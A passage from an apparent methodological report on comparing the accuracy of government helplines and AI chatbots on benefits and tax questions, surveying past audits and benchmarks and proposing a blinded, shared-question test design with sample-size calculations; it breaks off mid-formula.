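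No staff answered the Open Data Institute's questions, so its scores cannot show whether the models are better or worse than a helpline. The scores are more useful for comparing models with one another, though a lenient grader and faulty answer keys make those comparisons less reliable too. A summary on the Open Data Institute's website describes the test as covering "real public-service questions", but a language model wrote the questions.

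### What a single message leaves out

People who write test questions usually know the rule, so they know which facts to include. A one-message question about the heating grant would probably read: "I make $22,000 a year and live with my father, who is 71 and has no income. Can I get the grant?" Any chatbot that can find the rule should answer this correctly. The woman herself would not think to mention her father, so a one-message test leaves out the hardest part of an agent's job, which is probing for missing facts.

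A test that checks a chatbot's claims against an answer key can penalise it for asking a question first. In the Open Data Institute's benchmark, a reply that only asked the user's age would contain no claims that the key could support. The benchmark's method for detecting refusals also counts a reply as a refusal if it only points out a mistaken assumption in the question, even though that is sometimes the most useful reply. In a 2025 test, the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules.

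*Public Benefits Bench* measured how much difference a conversation makes to AI models' answers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built 459 scenarios about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit once called food stamps. SNAP policy experts validated the list of points each answer should contain. In a study published in June 2026, twelve models each worked through 230 scenarios under four conditions. In the conversations, software played the person asking about benefits and replied to the model's questions.

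| Average pass rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation added about 25 percentage points and web search only about 5. This resembles GAO's 1987 results, when agents did far worse on questions that required a probe. But a conversation gives a model more turns to mention the required points, so better probing may not explain the whole gain. Vals AI weights its averages by the points on the experts' lists, so a partial answer appears to earn partial credit, and 58.4 percent is not the share of people who would get a fully correct answer.

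The best model in the June study, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1 percent with both conversation and search. By 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9 percent, although it took an average of 30 minutes per scenario. Members of the public might not wait that long, though callers to state SNAP offices often wait more than an hour.

Vals AI concluded that the models are not yet reliable enough to advise on benefits without supervision. That may well be right, but no SNAP staff worked through the scenarios, so the test cannot show whether someone who relies on a model is worse off than someone who calls the state. Staff would have an advantage on questions that depend on a local office's unpublished procedures, where the models did especially badly, but they might do worse on other questions. A score of 77 percent could be far below or far above what staff achieve.

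### Tests by journalists

Journalists have run smaller tests, usually graded by people. In March 2024 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, with help from tax professionals, tested the AI assistants that TurboTax and H&R Block had added to their tax software. The assistants were wrong or unhelpful as much as half the time according to Steinhardt (2024) in *Tech Columnist*, and on more than half of the questions according to a WNYC Studios broadcast. Both figures describe early products from nearly three years ago and are no guide to what a taxpayer would find in December 2026.

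In 2026, Which? put 15 questions on personal finance, including tax, to the free versions of five AI tools. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria. The accuracy scores ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67 percent for Google's Gemini. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct. Copilot and Google's search summaries both gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

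Only one question tested whether the tools would ask for missing facts. The researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, and revealed a salary of £35,000 and a deposit of £10,000 only if the tool asked. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both. Gemini and Google's search summary asked only for the salary at first. Test callers use a background sheet in the same way, and the method would have been useful on more than one question.

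Google objected that the 15 queries Which? used were not a representative sample. The objection is fair, because the nine-point gap between the best and worst tools could easily change with another 15 questions. It applies even more to the six questions that the Canadian auditors put to chatbots. Which? also presented its test as a contest between its journalists and the chatbots, but published no scores for the journalists. The test found mistakes that matter to users, but it does not show whether people would have made fewer.

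### Caseworkers and a chatbot on the same questions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4 to draft 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, based on mistakes that government eligibility workers had made in real cases. Two experts in checking SNAP cases independently confirmed each answer. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles each took a 45-question test.

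The 31 caseworkers who worked without help got 49 percent right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing. A real chatbot, built for such caseworkers by the company Nava, got 85 percent on all the study's questions and between 76 and 82 percent on the sets of 45 that the caseworkers saw. The chatbot's lead of about 30 points is strong evidence in one respect, because it and the caseworkers answered the same questions and were graded with the same answer key.

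But 49 percent is probably too low as a human baseline for a helpline. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, whereas helpline agents can look things up. The caseworkers help clients with a dozen or more programmes, so they know each one less well than a specialist would. They thought only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and the questions were deliberately hard. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, although their scores were not significantly lower than the others'.

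Each question in the multiple-choice test came with a card listing facts about the client, such as age and disability. Neither the caseworkers nor the chatbot had to ask for these facts, so the test cannot show whether caseworkers are better at asking for them than a chatbot.

The other 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance and controlled how many were right.

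| Suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

More accurate suggestions helped, but caseworkers who saw almost perfect ones still got a quarter of the questions wrong. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without help. Caseworkers often did not accept correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on the easy questions by two-thirds. An agency that gives its staff a chatbot with an 85 percent score should therefore not expect callers to get right answers 85 percent of the time.

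### What people achieve with a chatbot's help

Members of the public may miss even more of the information a chatbot can provide. The best evidence comes from health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK, run between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command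 R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group did just as well on the course of action and better on the conditions.

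During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, compared with 94.9 percent when they were given the full text. Users had often left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with suspected gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Information was also lost after the model replied. It suggested about two conditions on average, only a third of which were relevant, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones.

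Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these results. On some sets of medical exam questions, the models scored above 80 percent, while people using them scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with software that played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. Its performance also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. Vals AI also uses a simulated user, so its pass rates may be higher than real claimants would achieve with the same models.

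The study concerns health, and its models are now more than two years old. The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, without a real patient's fear or knowledge of their own body. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but the researchers did not know whether gains on benchmarks would carry over to users. The loss could be much larger or smaller for tax. But a taxpayer, like a patient, has to describe the situation and choose what to believe in the reply, and a one-message test covers neither task.

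Test calls also miss part of this loss. GAO's callers had to get their facts across to an agent, as real callers must, but GAO scored only what the agent said, not what an ordinary listener would have done next. The Medicare agent who mistook "trunk strength" for space in a car could have read the script perfectly and still left the caller with the same misunderstanding. A comparison is unfair if it judges a chatbot by what its users go on to do and a helpline only by what its agents say.

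## What the audits have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main tests of helpline and office staff alongside the tests of chatbots. "Pass" and "fail" show how the testers scored a partial answer, a referral or a non-answer, and "out" means they excluded it from the rate. A dash means they published no rule or none applied.

| Test | Questions | Contacts | Source of questions | Answer key by | Probes required | Partial answers | Referrals | Non-answers | Base of the rate | Headline rate |
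|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, US tax line | 21 | 1,280 calls | GAO's earlier tests | GAO, with IRS agreement | No | Pass | Pass | Fail if cut off, out if never connected | Calls connected | 83% |
| 1987, US tax line | 21 | 1,574 calls | GAO | GAO | For a third of answers | Pass | – | Out | Questions answered | 79% |
| 1988, US tax line | 20 | 1,908 calls | GAO | GAO | For four-fifths of answers | – | – | Out | Questions answered | 64% |
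| 1989, US tax line | 62 | 14,876 calls | Real calls | IRS and GAO | On 48 questions | Fail | – | Out | Calls completed | 63% |
| 2003, Medicare billing lines | 4 | 300 calls | Carriers' websites | GAO, checked by CMS | No | Fail | Fail | – | Calls answered | 4% |
| 2004, Medicare public line | 6 | 420 calls | Common topics | GAO, checked by CMS | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | All calls | 61% |
| 2006, Medicare public line | 5 | 500 calls | GAO | GAO | – | Fail | Pass on one question | Fail | All calls | 67% |
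| 2016, Canadian business tax line | 4 | 224 calls | Business federation | Business federation | – | Fail | – | Out | Calls that got an answer | 69% |
| 2017, Canadian tax lines | 17 | 255 calls | Partly earlier tests | Auditor General's office | – | – | Pass if to a senior agent | Out | Calls connected | 71% |
| 2025, Canadian tax lines | At most 5, perhaps per call | 167 calls | Auditor General's office | Auditor General's office | – | Scored separately | – | – | Calls in each area | 17%, 54% and 56% |
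| 2025, US tax offices | 3 | 91 visits | TIGTA | IRS software | On 2 questions | – | Out | Out | Visits with help | 54% |
| 2025, Canadian chatbot Charlie | 6 | 6 | Auditor General's office | Auditor General's office | – | – | – | – | All questions | 33% (other AI tools 83%) |
| 2025, food-benefit caseworkers and a chatbot | 770 | 31 caseworkers, 45 questions each | Mistakes in real cases | Two experts | No | – | – | – | All questions | Caseworkers 49%, chatbot 85% |
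| 2026, GOV.UK Chat | Users' own | 1,338 answers reviewed | Users | None; graders used published standards | No | Fail | – | Out | Answers given | 90% |
| 2026, CitizenQuery | 22,066 | Up to 7,355 per model | Language model | Language model | No | Part credit | – | Out | Average score | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| 2026, Public Benefits Bench | 230 | 230 conversations per model | Vals AI | Vals AI, checked by experts | In effect | Part credit | – | – | Weighted average | 68% in June, 77% by October (best model) |
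| 2026, Which? | 15 | 15 per tool | Which? | Which? | On 1 question | Part credit | – | – | Average marks | 58% to 67% |

No two rows match in every column. Public Benefits Bench was the only chatbot test that gave the software a reason to ask for missing facts throughout the test. The American agencies had usually approved the reference answers in advance, which helps explain why they later disputed the scoring of incomplete responses but seldom the reference answers.

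### The same calls under a strict and a lenient rule

GAO recalculated its result in 1986. It had counted 968 of the 1,165 calls that connected as correct, or 83 percent. In 185 of those 968 calls, the agent had given a general answer without asking about the caller's case, and in another 53 the agent had only named a form or publication. When GAO stopped counting both groups as correct, 730 correct answers remained and the rate fell to 63 percent.

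The choice of which calls to count widens the range further, to 30 percentage points. Counting the 115 calls that never connected as failures lowers the strict rate to 730 out of 1,280, or 57 percent. Leaving out the 50 calls that ended before the agent answered raises the lenient rate to 968 out of 1,115, or 87 percent.

Reports on other tests include enough data for a similar calculation, though usually for only one rule at a time. For example, GAO's *IRS' Efforts To Help Taxpayers During the 1987 Tax Filing Season* (1987) lists partial answers separately, so that year's interim rate is 63 or 78 percent, depending on whether they count as correct.

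| Test | Strict | Lenient | Difference | What the lenient rule does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, US tax line | 63% | 83% | 20 points | Passes general answers and referrals to forms |
| 1987, US tax line, interim result | 63% | 78% | 15 | Passes partial answers |
| 1989, US tax line, weekly questions | 60% | 69% | 9 | Passes answers the IRS called "right" |
| 2003, Medicare billing lines | 4% | 46% | 42 | Passes partial answers |
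| 2004, Medicare public line | 61% | 68% | 7 | Leaves out non-answers |
| 2016, Canadian business tax line | 69% | 92% | 23 | Passes partial answers |
| 2017, Canadian tax lines | 63% | 71% | 8 | Passes referrals to a senior agent |
| 2025, Canadian benefits questions | 33% | 56% | 23 | Passes accurate but incomplete answers |
| 2025, Canadian business tax questions | 31% | 54% | 23 | Passes accurate but incomplete answers |
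| 2025, Canadian individual tax questions | 17% | 17% | 0 | Passes accurate but incomplete answers |
| 2025, US tax offices | 36% | 54% | 18 | Leaves out visits without help |

The choice of rule changes the result by 7 to 23 points in nine of the eleven rows. The smallest of these changes equals the gain that GAO reported for the IRS between 1990 and 1991, from 77 to 84 percent, after a year of effort by managers and staff. The result for the billing lines changes by 42 points because agents often knew part of a policy but not the billing code. The score for individual taxes in Canada is equally low under either rule.

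### A few questions produce most of the errors

In 2004, questions on the $600 drug credit and Part B made up a third of the Medicare calls but 69 percent of the inaccurate answers (84 of 122). In 2017, four of the 17 Canadian questions produced 53 percent of the wrong answers (about 39 of 74).

The 1986 tax test shows the same pattern. Agents scored above the overall rate on 15 of the 21 questions, but they scored 36 percent on gift tax, 43 percent on using a shorter tax form and 46 percent on gifts to charity. GAO asked one question about gift tax and two about each of the other subjects, and it is unclear whether the rates for the other subjects cover one question or both. The low scores therefore came from three to five questions, which accounted for 46 to 75 percent of the connected calls that ended without a correct answer.

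Some of this concentration is inevitable, because choosing the worst questions after seeing the results also favours the unlucky ones. If all 17 Canadian questions had been equally hard and the auditors had asked each one 15 times, the worst four would still have had about 35 percent of the errors by chance, compared with 24 percent if the errors were spread evenly. They actually had 53 percent.

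The billing lines are an exception, since agents failed on all four questions. In the 1989 tax test, most subjects had similar rates, but each rate is an average over several questions, one of which could have been very hard.

### Probing and recent changes in the law

GAO published separate rates for questions that needed a probe and for questions on recent tax changes. The rates for recent changes come from GAO for 1987 and from GAO and Stathis for 1988.

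| Type of question | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a probe | 56% | 61% |
| Needed no probe | 90% | 78% |
| Concerned a recent change in the law | 68% | 59% |
| Concerned older law | 82% | 72% |

Agents did worse on both kinds of difficult question in both years. The two kinds overlapped, however. If q is the share of answers that concerned recent law, the overall rates imply:

1987: 68q + 82(1 − q) = 79, so q = 0.21

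1988: 59q + 72(1 − q) = 64, so q = 0.62

About 82 percent of the 1988 answers came from questions that needed a probe and 62 percent from questions about recent law, so at least 44 percent came from questions that were both. GAO published no rate for that group, so the figures cannot show how much of the difficulty with new law was due to difficulty with probing.

The 2004 Medicare test only partly supports the idea that new rules cause errors. Half of its questions concerned the new drug card and its $600 credit. On answered calls, agents scored 62 percent on those three questions and 74 percent on the three about older rules. The whole gap came from the question about the credit, and without it agents scored 84 percent on the new programme. GAO noted that CMS had recently hired and trained many agents specifically to help callers choose a card. New rules seem to cause the most trouble when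 nobody has prepared staff for them. Agents can also fail on questions that need no probe, as they did on about a third of the answered Medicare calls.

Auditors sometimes choose difficult questions deliberately. GAO's *Adequacy of the Internal Revenue Service's Telephone Assistance to Taxpayers* reports that in 1978 a House subcommittee asked for questions based mainly on the changes made by the Tax Reform Act of 1976. The request made sense for legislators who wanted to know whether the IRS could explain their new law, but the result would have been a poor estimate of how agents handled ordinary calls.

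### Inside and outside tests

Agencies that monitor their own calls nearly always report fewer errors than outside testers find. In 1986 an IRS survey of 6,000 calls put accuracy at 93 percent, 10 points above GAO's lenient rate and 30 points above its strict one. Medicare's monitors and the Canadian tax agency's reviewers also reported accuracy of 93 or 94 percent, 23 to 33 points higher than outside testers found.

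The question mix explains part of these gaps, because the agencies' reviewers also heard account-specific calls, which are usually easier. GAO reports that in 2001 IRS agents were accurate on 79 percent of tax-law questions and 88 percent of questions about taxpayers' own returns. In 2002 the rates were 85 and 91 percent.

Letters provide better evidence that reviewers are also lenient. Stathis told Congress in 1988 that GAO had examined 718 letters from three IRS service centres and found critical errors, such as a wrong tax or an answer to a different question, in 31 percent of cases. The centres' own quality branches reported average error rates of 6, 10 and 20 percent. Those rates covered different material from GAO's, because the branches also checked work that involved no letter. But the branches had reviewed 62 of the letters in GAO's sample and found no critical errors, while GAO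 found them in 17 of the 62.

The gap between the IRS's and GAO's results almost disappeared in 1989, when both scored the same calls against the same key. The Canadian agency's own audit branch also got results fairly close to the outside auditors' when it made test calls. The method of testing appears to matter more than who employs the testers. Reviewers who listen to real calls without a detailed key find far fewer errors than testers who ask prepared questions and score the answers against a key.

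### No trend and no ranking

The published accuracy rates for the US tax line fell from 83 percent in 1986 to 79 in 1987 and 64 in 1988. Under the strict rule, the rate was 63 percent in both 1986 and the interim 1987 results, but the share of wrong answers rose from 13 to 22 percent. The service therefore got much worse in 1987 if one counts wrong answers, but no worse if one counts complete ones. Most of the later fall came from the larger share of questions that needed a probe.

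The earlier surveys are also hard to compare. In 1978 GAO asked 14 questions and called 20 of the 70 IRS sites over three days. In 1982 it asked 30 questions and called 49 of 52 sites over 48 days. GAO advised caution in comparing years but thought the comparisons useful as indicators of trends. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also changed its audits, testing only accuracy in 2017 and adding completeness in 2025.

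Comparisons between agencies are weaker still. Canada's accuracy rate was 71 percent in 2017 and Medicare's was 61 percent in 2004, but the audits scored calls differently. Canada's auditors left out calls that never reached an agent and counted referrals to a senior colleague as correct, while GAO counted non-answers and referrals as failures. If both rates cover only calls that got a reply, and referrals count as wrong, Medicare has 68 percent and Canada has 63. Even then, the questions differed, since Medicare's callers asked about drug cards and Canada's asked about tax.

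### Why there is no single human rate for AI to beat

GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent accuracy rate is higher than every headline rate for staff in the table, but lower than the 93 or 94 percent that agencies have reported from monitoring their own calls. Its rate drops to about 79 percent if the questions it declined to answer count as failures. That is below the 83 percent IRS agents scored in 1986 under a lenient rule and well above the 63 percent they scored under a strict one. Supporters and opponents of the chatbot could therefore each cite a genuine audit of human staff.

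The audits differ in their questions as well as their scoring rules, so using the same rule would not make their accuracy rates comparable. As Stathis put it in 1989, "How accurately IRS answers taxpayers will depend on the questions they ask." When GAO weighted its 1989 test by how often taxpayers asked similar questions, the accuracy rate fell only from 66 to 65 percent. The same adjustment to the 2025 Canadian test calls lowers the rate from 42 to 29 percent, because agents did worst on the busiest lines.

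Staff accuracy also varies by site and year. In 1989 the IRS's weakest site scored 52 percent and its strongest 73 percent on the same questions. On the joint test, the national rate rose from 63 percent in 1989 to 84 percent in 1991, so a chatbot that was clearly more accurate than the 1989 staff could have been less accurate than the 1991 staff.

Only one test in the table gave people and a chatbot the same questions and the same answer key. The caseworkers in that test scored 49 percent, but they could not look anything up, so their score is probably too low a bar for software meant to replace or assist a helpline.

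## A test that holds staff and AI systems to the same rules

A fair test gives a helpline and a chatbot the same questions under the same scoring rule, and lets each use whatever it normally uses to find an answer. The audits already supply most of the method, and software calls for a few additions. The design has eight steps:

1. Draw the questions from records of real contacts and weight them by question mix.
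2. Have experts fix the answer key, including the probes, before testing starts.
3. Have the same callers put the same questions to both services and reveal facts only when asked.
4. Reach each service through its public channel, at random times.
5. Ask the AI system each question several times, and record its version and the date.
6. Keep the questions secret from both operators until testing ends.
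7. Turn the conversations into plain transcripts and have graders score them without knowing the source.
8. Report each kind of result separately, with its cost to the caller.

### Questions from real contacts

Auditors who write their own questions can make a service look good or bad by choosing easy or hard ones. Using records of real contacts removes most of that choice. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with the doctors who run a drug advice service at a German hospital. They used 70 consecutive queries that the service had received in 2023, so they could not select easy or hard ones.

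Contact records can make some questions look more common than they are, because people may ring back when agents answer badly. The Canada Revenue Agency receives between 25 and 32 million calls a year from only about 16 to 17 million different callers. Counting each person once per subject corrects for repeat calls. People who use a chatbot may also ask different things from people who ring, so the auditor can draw half the questions from each service's records and publish a separate rate for each half.

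A sample drawn in proportion to traffic would contain many requests for addresses and opening hours, which both services probably answer well, and few questions about rare but valuable benefits. Auditors can include extra questions about these benefits, then give those questions less weight when they calculate the overall rate.

### An answer key that neither operator controls

Experts who work for neither operator should write the answer key from the law, because official guidance can be wrong, and a key based on it would give full marks to a chatbot that repeats the error. For each question, they should list the probes, the response points and any referral that would serve the caller as well as an answer. They should also try out the questions first, as Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did for *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*,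 their study of counsellors who give free Medicare advice across the United States. Five specialists reviewed the test scripts, and testers tried them at ten sites before the study began.

Operators will want to check the answer key, as the IRS and CMS did, but showing it to them early would reveal the questions. They can see it after the last test contact and before anyone scores an answer. By then, a chatbot's operator can look up the chatbot's replies and object only to the questions it got wrong. A panel that has not seen the replies should therefore rule on each objection, and any question the panel rejects should not count for either service.

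### The same callers and the same words

Each caller should test both the helpline and the chatbot, in random order, and open with the same sentence each time. If one group tested the helpline and another tested the chatbot, a gap between the groups, like the 12.5 points between two groups of IRS callers in 1989, could be mistaken for a difference between the services.

The rule about revealing facts only when asked has to cover broad questions too. If an agent says "tell me about your household", the caller should say that her father lives with her but not give his age. Chatbots often ask several questions in one message, and the caller should answer all of them.

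People don't type the way they talk. A chatbot user might enter only "heating grant income limit". The main comparison needs identical wording, but the auditor can run a second set of questions, worded the way real chatbot users type, and report it separately. Callers know whether they are dealing with a person and may unintentionally help one side, so someone should check every transcript for such help before the graders see it.

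### The public channel

Testers should use the web page that the public uses, not a developer's connection to the language model behind it, because the operator adds instructions, source documents and filters that can change the answers.

Testers should call at random times within the hours when the public rings, with more calls in the busier hours. Agents may be less rushed on quiet mornings, so testers should not call only then, even though it would save them a lot of waiting. The testers also need a rule for calls that never reach an agent. In autumn 2024 the Canadian agency went back to sending some callers to its automated service without offering them an agent. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada counted 8.6 million such calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year. A tester who gets a busy signal or is not offered an agent should log it and try again, up to three times. After the third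 failure the contact counts as a non-answer. The same limit should apply to a chatbot that is out of service.

### Repeated runs and secret questions

Ten calls about one question will usually reach ten different agents. Ten chatbot sessions reach the same software, but repeating the question is still useful because a generative chatbot can give a different answer each time. Each run needs a fresh session so that earlier messages cannot influence the reply. The auditor should report the average of all runs, not the best one, and show how many questions the chatbot got right every time, sometimes and never.

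The test date matters because operators change their software, often without notice. Krichevsky and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and published in October 2025, so their results don't show how accurate the tools of December 2026 are. Calls and chatbot sessions should take place in the same weeks. If the operator won't disclose the software version, the auditor can repeat a few fixed questions every day and watch for a sudden change in the answers.

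An operator that knows the questions can improve the chatbot's replies to every user at once by adding the answers to its source pages, while coaching thousands of agents takes longer. Typed questions also stay in the operator's records, so testing should last only a few weeks and each new round needs new questions.

The Canadian auditors were criticised in 2025 for their secrecy. Auditors can address this by publishing the questions, keys and transcripts after the test and then retiring the questions. GAO printed two of the 1989 questions, with their keys, after it and the IRS had agreed not to use them in 1990. Retiring published questions matters more now because language models are trained on published text. To compare one year with the next, auditors can leave about a third of the questions unpublished and reuse them in the following round.

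### Grading without knowing the source

Graders who know which answers came from software may mark them more harshly, or more kindly. Hiding the source is difficult. Krichevsky and colleagues deleted giveaway sentences, such as the chatbot's statement that it was an AI, and showed three doctors the chatbot's and the service's answers to each query in random order. The doctors still picked out the chatbot's answer in 98.6 to 100 percent of cases. Length alone would have been a strong clue, since the chatbot's median answer was 186 words and the service's was 77.

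The three doctors preferred the service's answer at least 97 percent of the time. They also found far more factual errors in the chatbot's answers, so the preference may well have been deserved. But all three had co-written the study and knew which answers were the chatbot's, so the study cannot rule out bias.

*Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model* describes a cruder way to disguise the source of a reply. The study tested a chatbot for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children that began and ended its replies with stock phrases of sympathy, so the researchers deleted the first and last one to three sentences of each reply. Doing this to advice on benefits could remove a deadline given in the last sentence.

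A safer method is to have an editor who does no scoring put every conversation into the same plain format. The editor removes greetings, hesitations and hold time from the calls, turns the chatbot's bullet points into sentences, and leaves every question and factual statement in place. The editor may unconsciously clarify an agent's muddled explanation, so graders should also score a random sample of calls from the recordings. If the two sets of scores differ, the editing has changed the result.

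After scoring a transcript, each grader also guesses whether the advice came from staff or an AI system. Random guesses would be right about half the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points over 200 transcripts. A grader who is right 55 percent of the time is therefore probably guessing, while a score of 80 percent would show that the grader can usually tell staff from AI.

If graders can still tell which answers came from the chatbot, the auditor can measure their bias directly. The editor rewrites 40 of the agents' answers in the chatbot's style and 40 of the chatbot's answers in an agent's style, without changing the advice. Different graders score the originals and the rewritten versions. Graders who judge only the content will give both versions about the same marks.

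A detailed key also helps, because scorers then check whether the deadline was there instead of judging which answer was better. In the drug advice study, the doctors, who had apparently been given no key, agreed almost perfectly on which answer they preferred (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether an answer contained a factual error (0.49). GAO and the IRS, who had a key, reached 0.77 in 1989 on kappa, another measure of agreement.

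### Kinds of error and what they cost

Dugan and colleagues show how much one accuracy rate can hide. Their testers, all aged 55 or over, tried to consult Medicare counsellors 306 times between September 2023 and August 2024. They failed 122 times, or 39.9 percent, most often because nobody rang back. In the 184 completed consultations, the average results per question were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
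| Accurate and complete | 40.0% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 34.3% |
| No substantive answer | 18.1% |
| Incorrect | 6.7% |

The counsellors' accuracy rate is 40 or 74 percent, depending on the rule used. An attempt had only about a 24 percent chance of producing a complete answer to a given question. Readers can calculate these figures because the study reports each kind of result separately.

The study also shows that a referral can be the best answer. Testers asked whether a doctor belonged to an insurance plan's network. Of 88 counsellors, 57 gave no substantive answer, for example by telling the caller to ask the plan. The researchers note that such a referral may help the caller more than a "correct" answer from a published directory, because the directories are often wrong. The answer key should therefore name such cases in advance. For other referrals, the tester should accept any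 transfer, or open the page the chatbot links to, and record whether the answer was there.

Some errors cost callers much more than others. The table gives invented results for 100 callers to each service, all entitled to the $600 heating grant from the first example. It assumes that a quarter of those who don't hear about the deadline apply too late.

| Result | Average loss per caller | Helpline | Chatbot |
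|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $0 | 60 | 70 |
| Partial answer, no deadline | $150 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer | $600 | 10 | 18 |
| Referral | Depends on what the caller does next | 10 | 5 |
| Non-answer | Depends on what the caller does next | 8 | 1 |

The chatbot is ten points more accurate, but its partial and wrong answers cost its users $11,700, compared with $7,800 for the helpline's callers. These figures assume that everyone who got a referral or a non-answer tried again and succeeded. If more than about 54 percent of those people gave up, the helpline's callers would lose more, because 18 of them left without an answer, compared with six of the chatbot's users.

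The loss assigned to each error is a judgment, and people will disagree about it. If the auditor publishes the error counts, readers can apply their own figures. Errors can differ greatly in seriousness. In the drug advice study, the service's worst errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a higher risk of bleeding, while the chatbot described tazobactam, which is given with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

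### One question scored for both services

In the heating grant example, the income limit is $20,000, or $24,000 if anyone in the household is 65 or older, and claims close on 31 March. The caller makes about $22,000 and mentions only when asked that she lives with her father, who is 71 and has no income.

The full rule is:

correct = (probe or conditional answer) and R1 and R2, with no false statement that would change what the caller does

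correct and complete = correct and R3

R1 is that the household qualifies, R2 is the deadline and R3 is the name of the form. At the end, the caller asks both services whether there is anything else she needs to know, and in this example neither adds anything.

| Entry | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks who lives with her, then how old her father is | Asks nothing, but says the limit is $24,000 "if anyone in your home is 65 or older" |
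| R1: she qualifies | Yes | Yes, if that condition applies |
| R2: 31 March | "By the end of March" | Missing |
| R3: form | Missing | Named |
| Score | Correct | Partial answer |

The chatbot's conditional answer earns the same credit as the agent's probing question, because the caller can check the condition herself. The chatbot fails only because it leaves out the deadline, and it would otherwise have scored higher than the agent.

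A conditional answer can also be wrong. Suppose the chatbot says, "If you are over 65, the limit is $24,000." The caller is not over 65, so she concludes that she does not qualify and loses $600. The answer is wrong because the higher limit applies if anyone in the household is over 65, not only the caller. "You may qualify under a higher limit in some circumstances" is a partial answer, because it is true but she can't tell whether it applies to her.

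Long answers are also a problem, because each fact a chatbot adds is another chance to make a mistake. The rule penalises an extra statement only if it is false and would change what the caller does, so a harmless mistake about the history of the grant does not count.

### How many contacts the test needs

Suppose that agents are right 60 percent of the time and the chatbot 70 percent. The auditor wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If all contacts were independent, each side would need:

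n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

The 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. Clustering by question raises the number of contacts needed. With ten contacts per question and a rho of 0.2, close to the 0.18 estimated for Medicare in 2004, the design effect is 2.8. The test then needs 2.8 times as many contacts, or about 990 on each side, spread over 99 questions.

Giving both services the same questions can reduce this number. With separate questions, one service might get a harder set and appear worse. When the questions are shared, a hard set lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them about the same.

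Medical researchers use the same idea when each hospital in a trial tries two treatments in turn. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain that the gain depends on how closely results under the two treatments go together within a hospital. Here, questions take the place of hospitals, and the two services take the place of the treatments. The formula in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* becomes:

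design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × rho − m × eta

Here m is the number of contacts per question on each side. Eta is the correlation between an agent's answer and the chatbot's answer to the same question, and it normally lies between zero and rho.

| Eta | Design effect | Questions | Contacts per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 99 | 990 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 64 | 640 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 29 | 290 |

If agents and the chatbot get different questions wrong, eta is zero and asking both the same questions does not reduce the number of contacts needed. In the last row, the same questions are hard for both services, and the test needs fewer than the 353 independent contacts. But 29 questions would be too few to give a reliable accuracy rate for either service alone. Nobody has measured eta for a helpline and a chatbot, so the auditor would need a small pilot to estimate it.

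The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's answers vary as much as the agents' do. In practice, a chatbot may give nearly the same answer every time. Its rho might be 0.8, and ten sessions on a question would then reveal little more than one. Giving each side its own rho changes the formula:

questions = 7.84 × (Ba + Bc − 2C + Wa/m + Wc/m) / 0.1²

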